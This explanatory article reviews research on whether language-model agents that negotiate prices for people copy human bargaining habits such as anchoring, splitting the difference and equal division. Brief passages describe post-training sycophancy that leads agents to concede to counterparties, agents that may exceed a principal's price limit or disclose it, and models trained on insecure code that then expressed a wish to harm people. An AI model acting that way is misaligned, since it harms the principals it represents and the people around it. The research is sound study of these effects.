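# Human bargaining habits in language-model agents that negotiate for people

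## Bargaining terms and the human habits used for comparison

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of human writing and can then write its own text. People and companies have begun to let such programs haggle over prices, trade goods and agree contract terms on their behalf. Because the programs learned from human writing, researchers ask whether they also bargain like people and make the same errors. The answer matters for judging whether some customers get worse deals than others, how easily the other side can manipulate such a program, and how far anyone can rely on the deals it makes.

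Researchers judge the programs against two standards. The first is what a bargainer who wants only money and never miscalculates would do, according to game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's result depends on the other side's choice. The second is what people actually do, which experiments and market records show is often quite different.

### A used-car sale

Suppose the owner of a used car has a standing offer of $18,000 from a dealer. A private buyer wants the car but could get an equally good one elsewhere for $22,000. The owner will not sell to this buyer for less than $18,000, and the buyer will not pay more than $22,000. Each limit is a reservation price, the worst price that side would accept. The range between the two limits is the zone of possible agreement. If the owner's limit were above the buyer's, there would be no such zone, and both would be better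 off not making a deal.

Any sale inside the zone leaves both sides better off than their alternatives. Their combined gain, called the surplus, is $4,000, and the price determines only how the two sides split it. At $19,000 the owner gains $1,000 over the dealer's offer and the buyer saves $3,000. At $20,000 each gains $2,000.

Now suppose that neither has time to haggle, and each sets up a language model to exchange messages with the other side. The owner and the buyer are then principals, the people or organisations for whom someone else negotiates, and the two language models are their agents. The counterparty of the owner's agent is whoever it negotiates with, either the buyer or the buyer's agent. An agent's knowledge of its task comes from its written instructions, often called a prompt, which specify whom it represents, what that principal wants and how to bargain.

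Neither side knows the other's reservation price, and much of the skill in haggling lies in estimating it while hiding one's own. If the buyer's agent reveals that it can pay up to $22,000, the owner's agent has little reason to settle for $20,000. Galinsky (2004), in *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, adds a target price, the result that would satisfy all of a negotiator's hopes. People who focus on their target open more aggressively and reach more profitable deals, so a principal who tells an agent only the limit leaves out a number that matters in human bargaining.

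Haggling over the price of the car is distributive bargaining because the surplus stays at $4,000 and any extra dollar for one side is a dollar less for the other. Integrative bargaining involves several issues that the sides value differently, so they can increase the surplus by trading one issue against another. Say the two have settled on $20,000 and still have to decide on the handover date and a set of winter tyres. Keeping the car for another month is worth $600 to the owner and would cost the buyer $100. The tyres are worth $500 to the buyer, while the owner could sell them for only $150. If the owner keeps the car for the month and includes the tyres, the owner's gain rises from $2,000 to $2,450 and the buyer's from $2,000 to $2,400, for a total surplus of $4,850. Meeting halfway on both issues, with a handover after two weeks and two of the four tyres, looks fair but would produce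 only half of the extra $850, for a surplus of $4,425 (taking half of each value).

Friendliness helps each side learn what the other cares about, which they need to know to find the better trade. Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, review earlier work in which cooperative pairs exchanged more information and created more joint value. They also cite a 1998 study by Barry and Friedman, in which agreeable people did well in integrative bargaining and poorly in distributive bargaining. So no single manner suits all bargaining, and a result from haggling over price alone may not hold for a contract with ten clauses.

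### Two bargaining games

Economists study bargaining in games simple enough to solve. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter provides a sum, say $100. One player, the proposer, offers a share to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, the game ends and both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, since even $1 is better than nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $99.

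In the alternating-offers game, the responder can answer with a counteroffer, but delay shrinks the money to be divided. The money is worth 1 at first, and each refusal multiplies its value by a factor d between 0 and 1. In a three-round version, the first player proposes in rounds one and three and the second player in round two, and a refusal in round three leaves both with nothing. One solves the game by working backward from the last round.

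Round three is an ultimatum game over a pie of d². The first player can keep practically all of it. In round two the pie is d, and the second player has to offer the first player at least d², because the first player can get that much by waiting. The second player therefore keeps d − d². In round one the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. The first player has to offer d − d², the amount that the second player could secure by refusing, and keeps the rest, 1 − d + d². With $100 and d = 0.5, the steps are these:

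| Round | Who proposes | Money left | Proposer keeps | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | First player | $25 | $25 | $0 |
| Two | Second player | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| One | First player | $100 | $75 | $25 |

Two players who both reason this way never reach the later rounds. The first player offers $25 at once, and the second player accepts. The first player can expect at least $75 in this game, whatever the value of d. With d = 0.9 the expression gives $91, because the first player loses little by waiting for the final ultimatum. With d = 0.1 it also gives $91, because a refusal would destroy nearly everything the second player hopes to share. Much of the advantage comes from making the last offer as well as the first. If the players can keep making offers forever, the first player's share becomes 1/(1 + d), about $67 at d = 0.5 and about $53 at d = 0.9.

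People do not bargain this way. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) reports that laboratory studies commonly find a bias toward equal division when both sides know the amount being divided. An equal division of the $100 gives the first player $25 less than the solution above.

The solution also assumes that both players know the size of the pie and know that the other is selfish and reasons correctly. In the car sale, neither side knows the other's limit. Keniston and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out the full set of rational solutions for haggles in which both sides have private information. A researcher can therefore say exactly how far an agent departs from theory in a three-round game, but not in a realistic haggle over a car. For the haggle, the researcher has to compare the agent with people or look at how much money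 it earned.

### How people bargain

In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004), Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, human proposers offered 40% of the pie, and responders rejected 16% of offers, giving up real money to do so. With larger pies, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected offers less often. Inexperienced players offered more than experienced ones.

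A proposer who offers 40% of $100 may be generous or prudent. If the responder is sure to accept $40, the proposer keeps $60. An offer of $20 leaves the proposer $80 if it is accepted, so it earns more on average only if responders accept more than three in four such offers. Economists separate the two motives with the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. Many people still give something, though less than proposers offer in the ultimatum game, which suggests that proposers act from both motives.

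The same ambiguity affects every comparison between agents and people. An inherited pattern is a bargaining habit that an agent shows because it learned from human text or its principal's instructions, not because the habit makes more money. An agent that offers $40 to a human responder may be earning as much as it can from someone who would refuse $20. If it still offers $40 to a counterparty that it knows will accept any amount, the habit costs its principal money and looks inherited.

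Anchoring, the pull of the first number mentioned on later judgments, is the human habit that bears most directly on haggling. Orr and Guthrie retell the classic demonstration in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2006). Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People estimated 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Expertise gives only limited protection. Galinsky describes an experiment in which customers brought a used car to German mechanics and suggested a value before asking for an estimate. Mechanics who heard DM 5,000 valued the car DM 1,000 higher than those who heard DM 2,800.

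The first offer in a negotiation can act as an anchor. In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) found across three experiments that whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better price. In one of these experiments, the sale of a factory, the price averaged $19.7 million when the buyers opened and $24.8 million when the sellers did, according to the blog LT Financial Services (2008). Oesch and Galinsky report in *First offers in negotiations* that the opening offers explained over half of the variation in final prices when nothing counteracted them. The advantage disappeared when the side receiving the offer focused on the opener's alternatives, the opener's reservation price, or its own target.

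Later work supports the effect but also finds drawbacks. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The size of the first offer correlated with the value of the agreement at 0.62, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This accounts for about 38% of the variation, which is still large but less than in the 2001 experiments. Ambitious first offers won better terms than moderate ones, but they also led to fewer deals and left the recipients less satisfied. All these effects shrank as the number of issues grew. Most laboratory studies had looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, which makes aggressive first offers look more effective than they are. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 million eBay negotiations, including failed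 ones, and found the same trade-off. Lower opening bids reduced the price but raised the risk of no sale.

If a moderate opening reliably gets the car owner $20,000 and an aggressive one gets $21,000 if the buyer stays, the aggressive opening raises the owner's gain from $2,000 to $3,000. Its average gain is higher as long as the buyer walks away less than a third of the time.

Anchoring in a negotiation may not always be a mistake. An asking price contains some information about the seller, unlike a wheel spin used to anchor estimates about Africa. Oesch and Galinsky note that negotiators use the first offer to estimate the other side's reservation price, which is sensible when they have nothing better to go on. The mistake is giving the offer too much weight. If an experiment on agents shows only that final prices move with first offers, researchers cannot tell whether the agents made this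 mistake or a sensible inference, unless the first offer was plainly arbitrary or the agents already had better information.

Once a buyer and seller have each named a price, they tend to meet in the middle. Backus and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied haggling in over 25 million eBay listings. The site's rules resemble the alternating-offers game, as NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* explains. A buyer proposes a price below the listed one, and the seller has 48 hours to accept, refuse or counter. The buyer then has the same choice, and each side gets up to three turns. About a third of these haggles ended in immediate agreement, as theory predicts when both sides know everything relevant. Most ended later or without a deal. A side with better outside options got a better result, which also fits theory. Theory did not account for people answering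 concessions with concessions, step by step, or for their preference for making and accepting offers halfway between the last two.

Keniston and colleagues found the same preference in seven settings, among them insurance claims, rickshaw fares, trade tariffs and sales of used cars between businesses. If a seller has asked $200 and a buyer has bid $160, the seller's next offer is often $180. People accepted an offer at the exact midpoint more often than an offer slightly better for them. A bargainer who wanted only money would not do that, so people seem to regard the midpoint itself as the fair outcome.

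Splitting the difference does not always divide the surplus equally. In the car example, if the owner asks $21,000 and the buyer bids $19,000, they split the difference at $20,000 and each gains $2,000. If the owner asks $23,000 instead, the midpoint rises to $21,000, and the owner gains $3,000 and the buyer $1,000. The habit therefore rewards extreme openings, but only up to a point, since Keniston and colleagues found sellers less willing to split the difference with a buyer whose bid was extremely low.

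The tone of a message can affect the final price even when the opening offer is the same. Jeong and colleagues told some negotiators to be warm and friendly and others to be tough and firm, and had all of them open with the same offer. When the researchers posed as iPhone buyers on Craigslist, a classified advertising site, tough messages got larger discounts. They then had pairs of people haggle over an antique sugar bowl in the laboratory, and warm buyers paid about 15% more, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). Outside raters saw the tough buyers as more dominant. A likely reason for the price difference is that politeness reads as weakness when neither side knows who is in the stronger position. Jeong and colleagues also found that the counterparts of tough negotiators enjoyed the exchange no less, and that most people expect warm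 messages to bring better prices.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, has faced allegations of data fraud over other papers. The other three told Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in Gino's joint work, that she collected none of the data for this one, and in 2023 they were preparing an independent audit. Other research also supports the main result. In *Being tough or being nice?* (2014), Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues combined 34 studies of distributive bargaining and found that hard strategies brought more money, while soft ones led to better feelings. That partly contradicts the finding that toughness does not reduce goodwill. The two findings can be reconciled if people resent a hard demand more than a curt sentence, since Jeong and colleagues varied the tone and kept the opening offer constant.

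Human bargaining also varies with the race and gender of the people involved, as research on car sales has found, and with whether a representative's principal is watching.

### From language model to negotiator

A language model is trained in two broad steps. In pretraining, the model guesses each next word (or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and its internal numbers are adjusted to make the correct word more probable. Stories, forum posts, sales manuals and records of real haggling all contain regularities that improve these guesses, for instance that a counteroffer usually falls between the last two prices. This step does not reward good deals. In post-training, developers train the model further with examples of the answers they want and with scores that people, other models or automatic checks give to the model's own answers. This makes the model helpful and polite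 and teaches it to follow instructions.

The model becomes a negotiator when a principal, or a company that sells the service, writes instructions such as to buy a particular car for the client, pay no more than $22,000, try for $19,000 and stay courteous. Ordinary software gives the model these instructions and all the messages so far, sends its reply to the counterparty, waits for an answer, and repeats the cycle until one side accepts or gives up. The software also makes the payment if the principal permits it. The $22,000 limit is just part of the instruction text, so it influences what the model writes but doesn't bind it. Unless the software checks every outgoing message, the agent can still agree to $22,500 or tell the seller what the limit is.

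## Why a model trained on human text might bargain like a person

An agent that splits the difference, or gives way when a counterparty gets tough, may do so for one or more of four reasons. It may be copying the people whose writing it learned from. Post-training may have made it too agreeable. Its instructions may carry over the habits of the principal who wrote them. Or the rules of the negotiation may push any bargainer, human or not, toward the same behaviour. Developers can change the training, principals can rewrite their instructions and marketplace operators can change their rules, but a change won't help much if the cause lies elsewhere.

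### Imitation

A program predicts text better if it can work out what kind of person is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by a single author, without naming the author's type. Andreas trained a small language model on these articles and, partway through an article, could identify the author's type from the numbers inside the model with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set those numbers to their average for the first type of author, 89% of what the model wrote fitted that type. The model could continue a text as a particular author would, even though it had no consistent beliefs of its own.

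An agent's instructions can work like the opening of a script. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that the most plausible reply is the one we would expect from somebody who fits the description in the prompt. An agent told to sell a car therefore writes what a car seller would write. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor, because the conversation keeps changing the role. If a buyer says for ten messages that they have little money, the exchange may start to resemble a story in which the seller relents.

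Their argument concerned models before post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend it to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining gives a model a large repertoire of characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from models that were trained to write insecure code when the requests hadn't asked for it, and then expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code. A change in the Assistant's character would explain these results better than a coding habit alone. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the default, not something developers have to add.

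If an agent bargains by imitating people, it should keep a human habit even when the habit costs the person it represents money. The habit should also change with the person described in the instructions, a tendency that *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) calls role coherence. The prediction fails if agents drop a habit as soon as it no longer gets them a better deal, or if they haggle the same way for a hardened dealer and a shy student.

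Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their idea explains. The idea can also be hard to refute, because they attribute unhuman mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a model's limited ability to portray its character. One could explain away any unhuman bargaining the same way, so a useful test has to specify in advance which habit should appear and what it should cost.

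### Too agreeable after post-training

Post-training rewards answers that people rate highly, so it can increase sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user thinks even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy grows when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highly rated answers the model could already give.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) includes a formula that shows how a modest preference among raters can change a model's behaviour a lot. In a standard version of training on ratings, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's rating and β controls how close the model stays to its original behaviour. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model would originally concede to a tough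 demand 30% of the time and hold firm 70% of the time, and raters score conceding β higher than holding firm. Conceding then has a weight of 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82, against 0.7 for holding firm, so the trained model concedes 54% of the time. If the difference in ratings is 2β, it concedes 76% of the time.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) applies the idea to negotiation, arguing that an agent that has learned to be broadly agreeable has an incentive to concede too early or accept the counterparty's framing, even if its reasoning is sound. The weak point in this argument is that raters reward a model for pleasing its user, and in a negotiation the user is the principal, who loses when the agent concedes. For the argument to hold, the habit has to spread from pleasing the user to pleasing whoever is writing to the model.

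If post-training makes a model more accommodating, an agent should concede earlier than the same model did before post-training, and earlier than people do. People usually trade concession for concession, so an agent that keeps giving way and gets nothing back is not reproducing the average human pattern. It could still be imitating one kind of person, such as a polite shop assistant. That explanation becomes less likely if the agent gives way just as quickly when its instructions describe a ruthless dealer.

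A model that is bad at bargaining can look like one that is too agreeable. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a model often conceded too much when it met resistance, and that training on negotiation made it more selective. Both findings are consistent with either explanation.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models, each matching a model before post-training with a post-trained one from the same provider. They gave both models the record of a game up to the point where a human player had to decide, and measured the probability each model assigned to the possible choices. Some of the 10,050 decisions came from alternating-offers games and haggling over prices.

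The models without post-training predicted people far better than the post-trained models did. They won 75 of 79 valid comparisons in the alternating-offers game and 25 of 26 in the price haggle. In the first round, however, the post-trained models won by 61 to 32 in the alternating-offers game and by 39 to 33 in the price haggle. From the second round on, the post-trained models lost by 82 to 4 and by 56 to 1. Prompts that cast the model as selfish or emotional did not eliminate the difference.

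Pretraining evidently teaches a model how people react to earlier moves in a negotiation, including how they retaliate and return favours. Shapira and colleagues think that post-training moves a model toward behaviour that people approve of. Such a model can look human in a one-round game, where many people do what they are supposed to do, but fail to match them when the bargaining goes back and forth.

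This does not establish that post-trained agents concede too early. A model can predict that a person will refuse an offer and still accept the offer itself, and a count of wins does not show whether the losing models overestimated or underestimated acceptance. Norms also differ in the behavior they favor. In one-round games with two choices per player, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to game theory's solution. In the ultimatum game, that solution is a token offer, while most people would approve of something near half.

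In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They trained each of two pretrained models on each of two collections of example requests and answers, repeating each combination three times, and tested the resulting models for 32 biases. To test for anchoring, they asked a model how much of a resource it would allocate, with or without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%.

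Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same later training examples. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by later examples scored 0.028. Both scores are low, and only the first was statistically significant. Grouping by pretraining also scored higher for a second pair of pretrained models. This suggests that an agent's response to anchors comes mostly from pretraining. The later training used example answers to copy, not human ratings, so the experiment has little bearing on agreeableness.

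After their usual further training, one of the two models overvalued sure gains, as people do, while the other leaned the opposite way. This complicates the imitation account, because both models had learned from human text and that evidently does not guarantee a human bias.

### Instructions as an incomplete contract

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what to do in every situation. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra treat a principal's instructions as such a contract. Suppose the car owner writes "start high and never go below $18,000", and the buyer offers $19,500 with payment today. The instructions don't cover this offer, so the agent's answer depends on the rest of the text and on training that the owner cannot inspect. An employer can pay a human representative by results, but a principal can influence a model only through the text. Imas and colleagues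 call the resulting risk "specification hazard".

Different people will write different instructions for the same task. An anxious owner selling a car may stress that it has to sell this week, while a patient one may describe when to walk away. Imas and colleagues expect an agent's behavior to depend more on who wrote its instructions as people test and revise them, because each person keeps making changes until the results look right to them.

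If an agent bargains like the person who wrote its instructions, that person's traits should affect the final price, even when everyone has the same model and goal and the agent is never told those traits. To test this, Imas and colleagues had people write instructions for agents that traded a used car, and paid each person according to the surplus their agent won. Prices could also differ by chance, since a model can respond differently to identical instructions. The explanation therefore fails if prices vary no more between writers than between repeated runs of one writer's instructions. In the experiment, the writers' traits did help predict the results.

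An agent may bargain differently from the person it represents, since someone too embarrassed to make a low bid face to face may happily write instructions to make one. A person's traits can affect the agent through the content of the instructions, such as the target price, or through their tone, from which the model may infer that the writer is timid and bargain timidly itself. To separate the two effects, researchers could rewrite all the instructions in one neutral style while keeping every number and rule. Any differences between agents that disappeared after the rewrite would suggest imitation, and the rest would come from the content.

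### The structure of the game

Fair offers can arise without any fairness norm to copy. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes an evolutionary model of a one-round bargaining game in which fair division emerges once proposers can find out which deals a responder has accepted before. A responder known to have taken $10 will probably be offered $10 again. Refusing a low offer loses money today, but a reputation for refusing can bring better offers later.

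Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, studied a different human-looking pattern, in which a group splits into opposed camps. They showed each agent only a small piece of a hidden national flag. In the main version, one randomly chosen agent at a time told another its guess, and the researchers periodically asked every agent which country the flag belonged to. Accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. In one example, a group of four lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 correctly agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flags both have red and white vertical stripes.

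Pavlova and Tanaka reproduced the pattern with a mathematical model that contains no language. Some agents have evidence that settles the question for them, rightly or wrongly, and never change their minds. The others copy whomever they happen to hear, with a slight bias toward the truth. If a fraction a of agents see misleading evidence, the chance that a group of N contains none of them is (1 − a)^N. In one illustration, a is about 0.16, so the chance is 50% for four agents, 6% for 16 and practically zero for 64. Large groups therefore nearly always have stubborn members on both sides, so both beliefs persist among the rest.

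Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, reports that Pavlova thinks the models probably did not learn this polarisation from people and attributes it to the structure in which the agents work. The mathematical model only partly supports this view. It proves that copying and mixed evidence are enough to produce camps, but the agents in the experiment had all learned from human text, and Pavlova and Tanaka chose some of the mathematical model's settings to match the trends they had observed. The choice of language model also mattered. In a separate test where some agents saw a piece that identified the flag beyond doubt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept the right answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned it as contrary reports accumulated.

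The structural account predicts that programs trained only on what they earn, without any human text, will develop the same bargaining habits under the same rules. It also predicts that changing the rules will change every model's habits.

### What an equal split can prove

Suppose the two agents in the car sale settle on $20,000, which gives each principal half of the $4,000 surplus. They may have copied a human norm of equal division. They may also have chosen $20,000 because it is a round number, which can make it a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to choose it. Or equal division may be good strategy. *Information Bargaining* cites an analysis of a large dataset in which people accepted equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones, so an agent bargaining with people may do well to offer exactly half.

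Changing the numbers would help separate these explanations. If the reservation prices were $18,600 and $22,600, and both agents were told them, the equal split would be $20,600, while $20,000 would still be the rounder number. In a second step, the buyer's agent would be required to accept any price up to $22,600. A seller's agent that aims only to get the most money will then ask for $22,600, since it no longer risks a refusal or has to guess what the buyer expects. If it still asks for $20,600, it is following a norm at its principal's expense.

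The dictator game also removes the fear of refusal, but people typically still give away 20 to 30%, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) links these gifts to the discomfort of departing from an equal split, which depends on how large the departure is and how much the giver cares about rules.

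Famous games like the dictator game and the ultimatum game are less informative about language models, because the training text includes descriptions of the human results. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models refused unfair offers more often after prompts meant to induce sadness or disgust, as people do. The paper notes that such effects may be well represented in the training data. Likewise, a model that gives away 25% in the dictator game may be repeating a published average, and might not be as generous when negotiating the price of winter tyres. Researchers can test for this by putting the same game into an unfamiliar story with unusual amounts.

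Even a costly equal split in an unfamiliar game would not reveal which stage of training produced it, since raters may also reward fair-sounding answers. That takes further comparisons, for which the accounts predict different results:

| Change | Imitation | Post-training | Instructions | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The counterparty can no longer refuse | Habit stays | Generosity stays | Depends on the author | Habit fades |
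| Use the model as it was before post-training | Habit stays | Early concessions fade | Authors still differ | Habit stays |
| Give all principals the same instructions | Habit stays | Early concessions stay | Differences between principals vanish | Habit stays |
| Use programs that never learned from human text | Habit vanishes | Early concessions vanish | No prediction | Habit stays |

The last comparison is practical only in games played with numbers, because a program needs human text to learn to haggle in words. For conversations about price, researchers have to test the structural account by using the same model and changing the rules of the negotiation.

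## Games between language models: first offers, concessions and round numbers

Letting two agents bargain with each other is an easy way to observe their habits. Researchers can run thousands of games, change one number at a time, and know both sides' reservation prices, whereas nobody knows both in a real sale. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues introduced the usual design in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) and released it as software called NegotiationArena. Other studies still use it, including *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), which examines how the language in which agents negotiate affects the result.

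### The standard design

The researcher tells each agent its role and what the item is worth to it, and asks it to get the best result it can. The agents then take turns until one side accepts or the turns run out, and the software calculates each side's payoff.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated three of the NegotiationArena games with six newer models. The first game is a sale, priced in an invented currency called ZUP. In the main version, the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer, so the surplus is 20. The seller always makes the first offer. Suppose the seller asks for 56, the buyer bids 44, the seller lowers its ask to 52, and the buyer accepts. The seller earns 12 and the buyer 8. If the buyer had accepted the first ask, the seller would have earned 16 and the buyer 4. Without a deal, both earn nothing.

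The second game is an ultimatum game with several turns. The two sides can exchange proposals, and both lose everything only if the responder rejects the last offer or time runs out. Unlike in the classic version, the responder can therefore refuse an early offer without either side losing anything.

In the third game, each agent starts with a stock of two resources and may trade with the other. Its instructions are to maximise its total resources, and its payoff is the change in the number of items it holds. Trading cannot create items, so an agent that gives ten units of one resource for six of the other scores −4, and its counterparty scores +4. Ríos and colleagues deliberately left the goal vague to see whether agents would collect one resource or balance the two. An agent that gives up four items to balance its stock has arguably followed its instructions but still gets a negative score,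 so a low payoff in this game is weak evidence of bad bargaining.

### Does the first offer set the price?

To test for anchoring, Ríos and colleagues used self-play, in which copies of the same model take both sides. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 sales. The seller's value varied at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's between 60 and 80. To compare games with different values, Ríos and colleagues rescaled each price as

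(price − seller's value) / (buyer's value − seller's value)

so that 0 means the seller gains nothing and 1 means the buyer gains nothing. They then ranked the games by first proposal and by final price and compared the two rankings. The correlation was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It stayed high when they changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. For Claude it ranged from 0.71 at the lowest temperature to 0.90 at the highest, and for Gemini it barely moved.

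Ríos and colleagues conclude that better reasoning has not eliminated anchoring in models. But first and final prices can be strongly linked without any bias. In the three-round game solved earlier, two perfectly rational players settle on the first offer, so the first and final prices are always the same. Rational players may also settle quickly when they have private information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, compares agents with a theoretical solution in which the two sides agree within two rounds whenever a deal can benefit both.

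The two prices may also share a cause. A model's replies vary by chance, so a seller's agent may start one game like a tough dealer and the next like a relaxed one. If it keeps up the role, it will open higher and hold out longer in the tough game, even if the buyer ignores the opening price.

A seller with high costs will naturally both ask more and settle for more, and rescaling the prices should remove that effect. Unfortunately, it introduces another problem, because the same two private values enter into both of the rescaled prices. Imagine a market in which every sale opens at 50 and closes at 45, whatever the item is worth to either side:

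| Seller's value | Buyer's value | First price, rescaled | Final price, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The first offer seems to raise or lower the final price, although neither price has moved. If private values vary over the same ranges as in the experiment, the correlation between the two prices in this imaginary market is above 0.9. Adding independent random changes with a standard deviation of 2 ZUP to each price still leaves the correlation above 0.7.

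Opening prices in the actual games did bunch around a few numbers, especially 50, so the correlations of 0.78 and 0.91 mix any true anchoring with an unknown amount of this arithmetic. Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping both private values fixed or, better, by having the software choose the opening price at random and measuring how much the final price changes with it.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, came closer to such a test by changing the seller's behaviour themselves. They took 161 products from a collection of Craigslist negotiations and had two copies of a model, with randomly chosen personalities, haggle over each product twice. In the first condition, they gave neither side advice about opening offers. In the second, they told the seller to start above its target price. In the third, they also told the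 buyer about this tactic.

The agents knew their target prices but had no reservation prices. Takenami and colleagues added limits afterwards to calculate payoffs. For a seller hoping for $200 and a buyer hoping to pay $100, the formula puts the seller's limit at $130 and the buyer's at $170. Converted into prices for such a product, the average results were:

| Model on both sides | No advice | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
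|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $173 | $199 | $194 |
| GPT-4 | $156 | $194 | $185 |
| Llama 3 | $141 | $185 | $171 |
| Qwen2.5 | $169 | $197 | $183 |

One sentence advising the seller to open high raised the price by between $26 and $44. Warning the buyer that the seller had inflated the asking price on purpose reversed only part of the increase, from about a sixth for GPT-4o to half for Qwen2.5. A buyer that used the asking price only to estimate the seller's limit should have ignored most of it after the warning. The partial reversal therefore suggests real anchoring but doesn't prove it, because advice to open high may also make a seller's agent concede less for the rest of the conversation. The buyers also had no spending limit, so the experiment probably exaggerates what an agent with a firm budget would lose.

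Takenami and colleagues also kept the seller's model fixed and gave the buyer's role to o1 and QwQ, two models that write out long reasoning before they reply. These buyers lost less to a high opening offer. An agent's assigned personality, such as how agreeable it was, was not significantly related to how susceptible it was to a high opening. The result for reasoning models seems to contradict Ríos and colleagues, whose more strongly anchored model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reasons before it answers. Takenami and colleagues' measure is sounder because they compared the same products with and without the high opening.

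First offers also matter when agents negotiate over several issues. For *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents in such negotiations what the other side cared about. The agents took this in early and described it accurately in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better deals. They made concessions that the other side valued without consistently asking for something valuable in return. In the car sale, the owner's agent might learn that the buyer wants the winter tyres and include them for nothing, when it could have asked for the owner to keep the car for another month.

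When language models negotiated with each other over many issues, the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how much each side valued each issue. Requiring the agents to state what they wanted in exchange for every concession made individual messages look shrewder but did not make the agreements more efficient. Among people, first offers have less effect as the number of issues grows. Strong anchoring in a negotiation over many issues may therefore be a weakness of the models more than a copy of human behaviour.

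### Round opening prices

Ríos and colleagues compared sellers' private values with their opening prices in the 100 games. The values were spread between 20 and 40, but the opening prices clustered on a few numbers, mostly 50 and other multiples of 5. A seller whose item cost 22 and one whose item cost 38 would both tend to ask for 50. The researchers call this semantic anchoring, meaning that the model picks a number that sounds like a price instead of calculating one from its costs.

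They warn that counterparties could exploit such predictable behaviour. But a standard price also protects the seller, because a buyer who hears 50 learns little about the seller's costs. If a seller always asked for 1.5 times its cost, a buyer could work out the cost. The sellers couldn't know it, but every buyer in these games would have paid at least 60. Since a seller rarely gets more than its first ask, each opening at 50 gave up at least 10 ZUP.

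A sale at 50 also splits the surplus equally in the average game, because the private values averaged 30 and 70. This is a coincidence of the ranges the researchers chose, but readers could easily mistake it for a fairness norm.

### How the advantage shifts from seller to buyer

In another set of self-play games, Ríos and colleagues widened the zone of possible agreement from 10 to 90 ZUP and played 20 games at each width. Sellers earned more than buyers in narrow zones and less in wide ones. The advantage shifted from sellers to buyers at a width of about 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ríos and colleagues treat this crossover point as part of each model's "strategic signature" and suggest that Gemini subjectively values the item more when it is selling.

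Private information offers a simpler explanation. A seller that doesn't know the buyer's limit cannot raise its price to match it. Suppose the seller's cost stays at 40 and the agents usually settle at 65. When the buyer's limit is 70, the seller gets 25 of the 30 available. When the limit is 120, the seller still gets 25, but the buyer gets 55. The two earn the same when the zone is 50 wide, which is where Claude's advantage changed sides. Gemini's changeover at 65 would correspond to a usual markup of 32.5.

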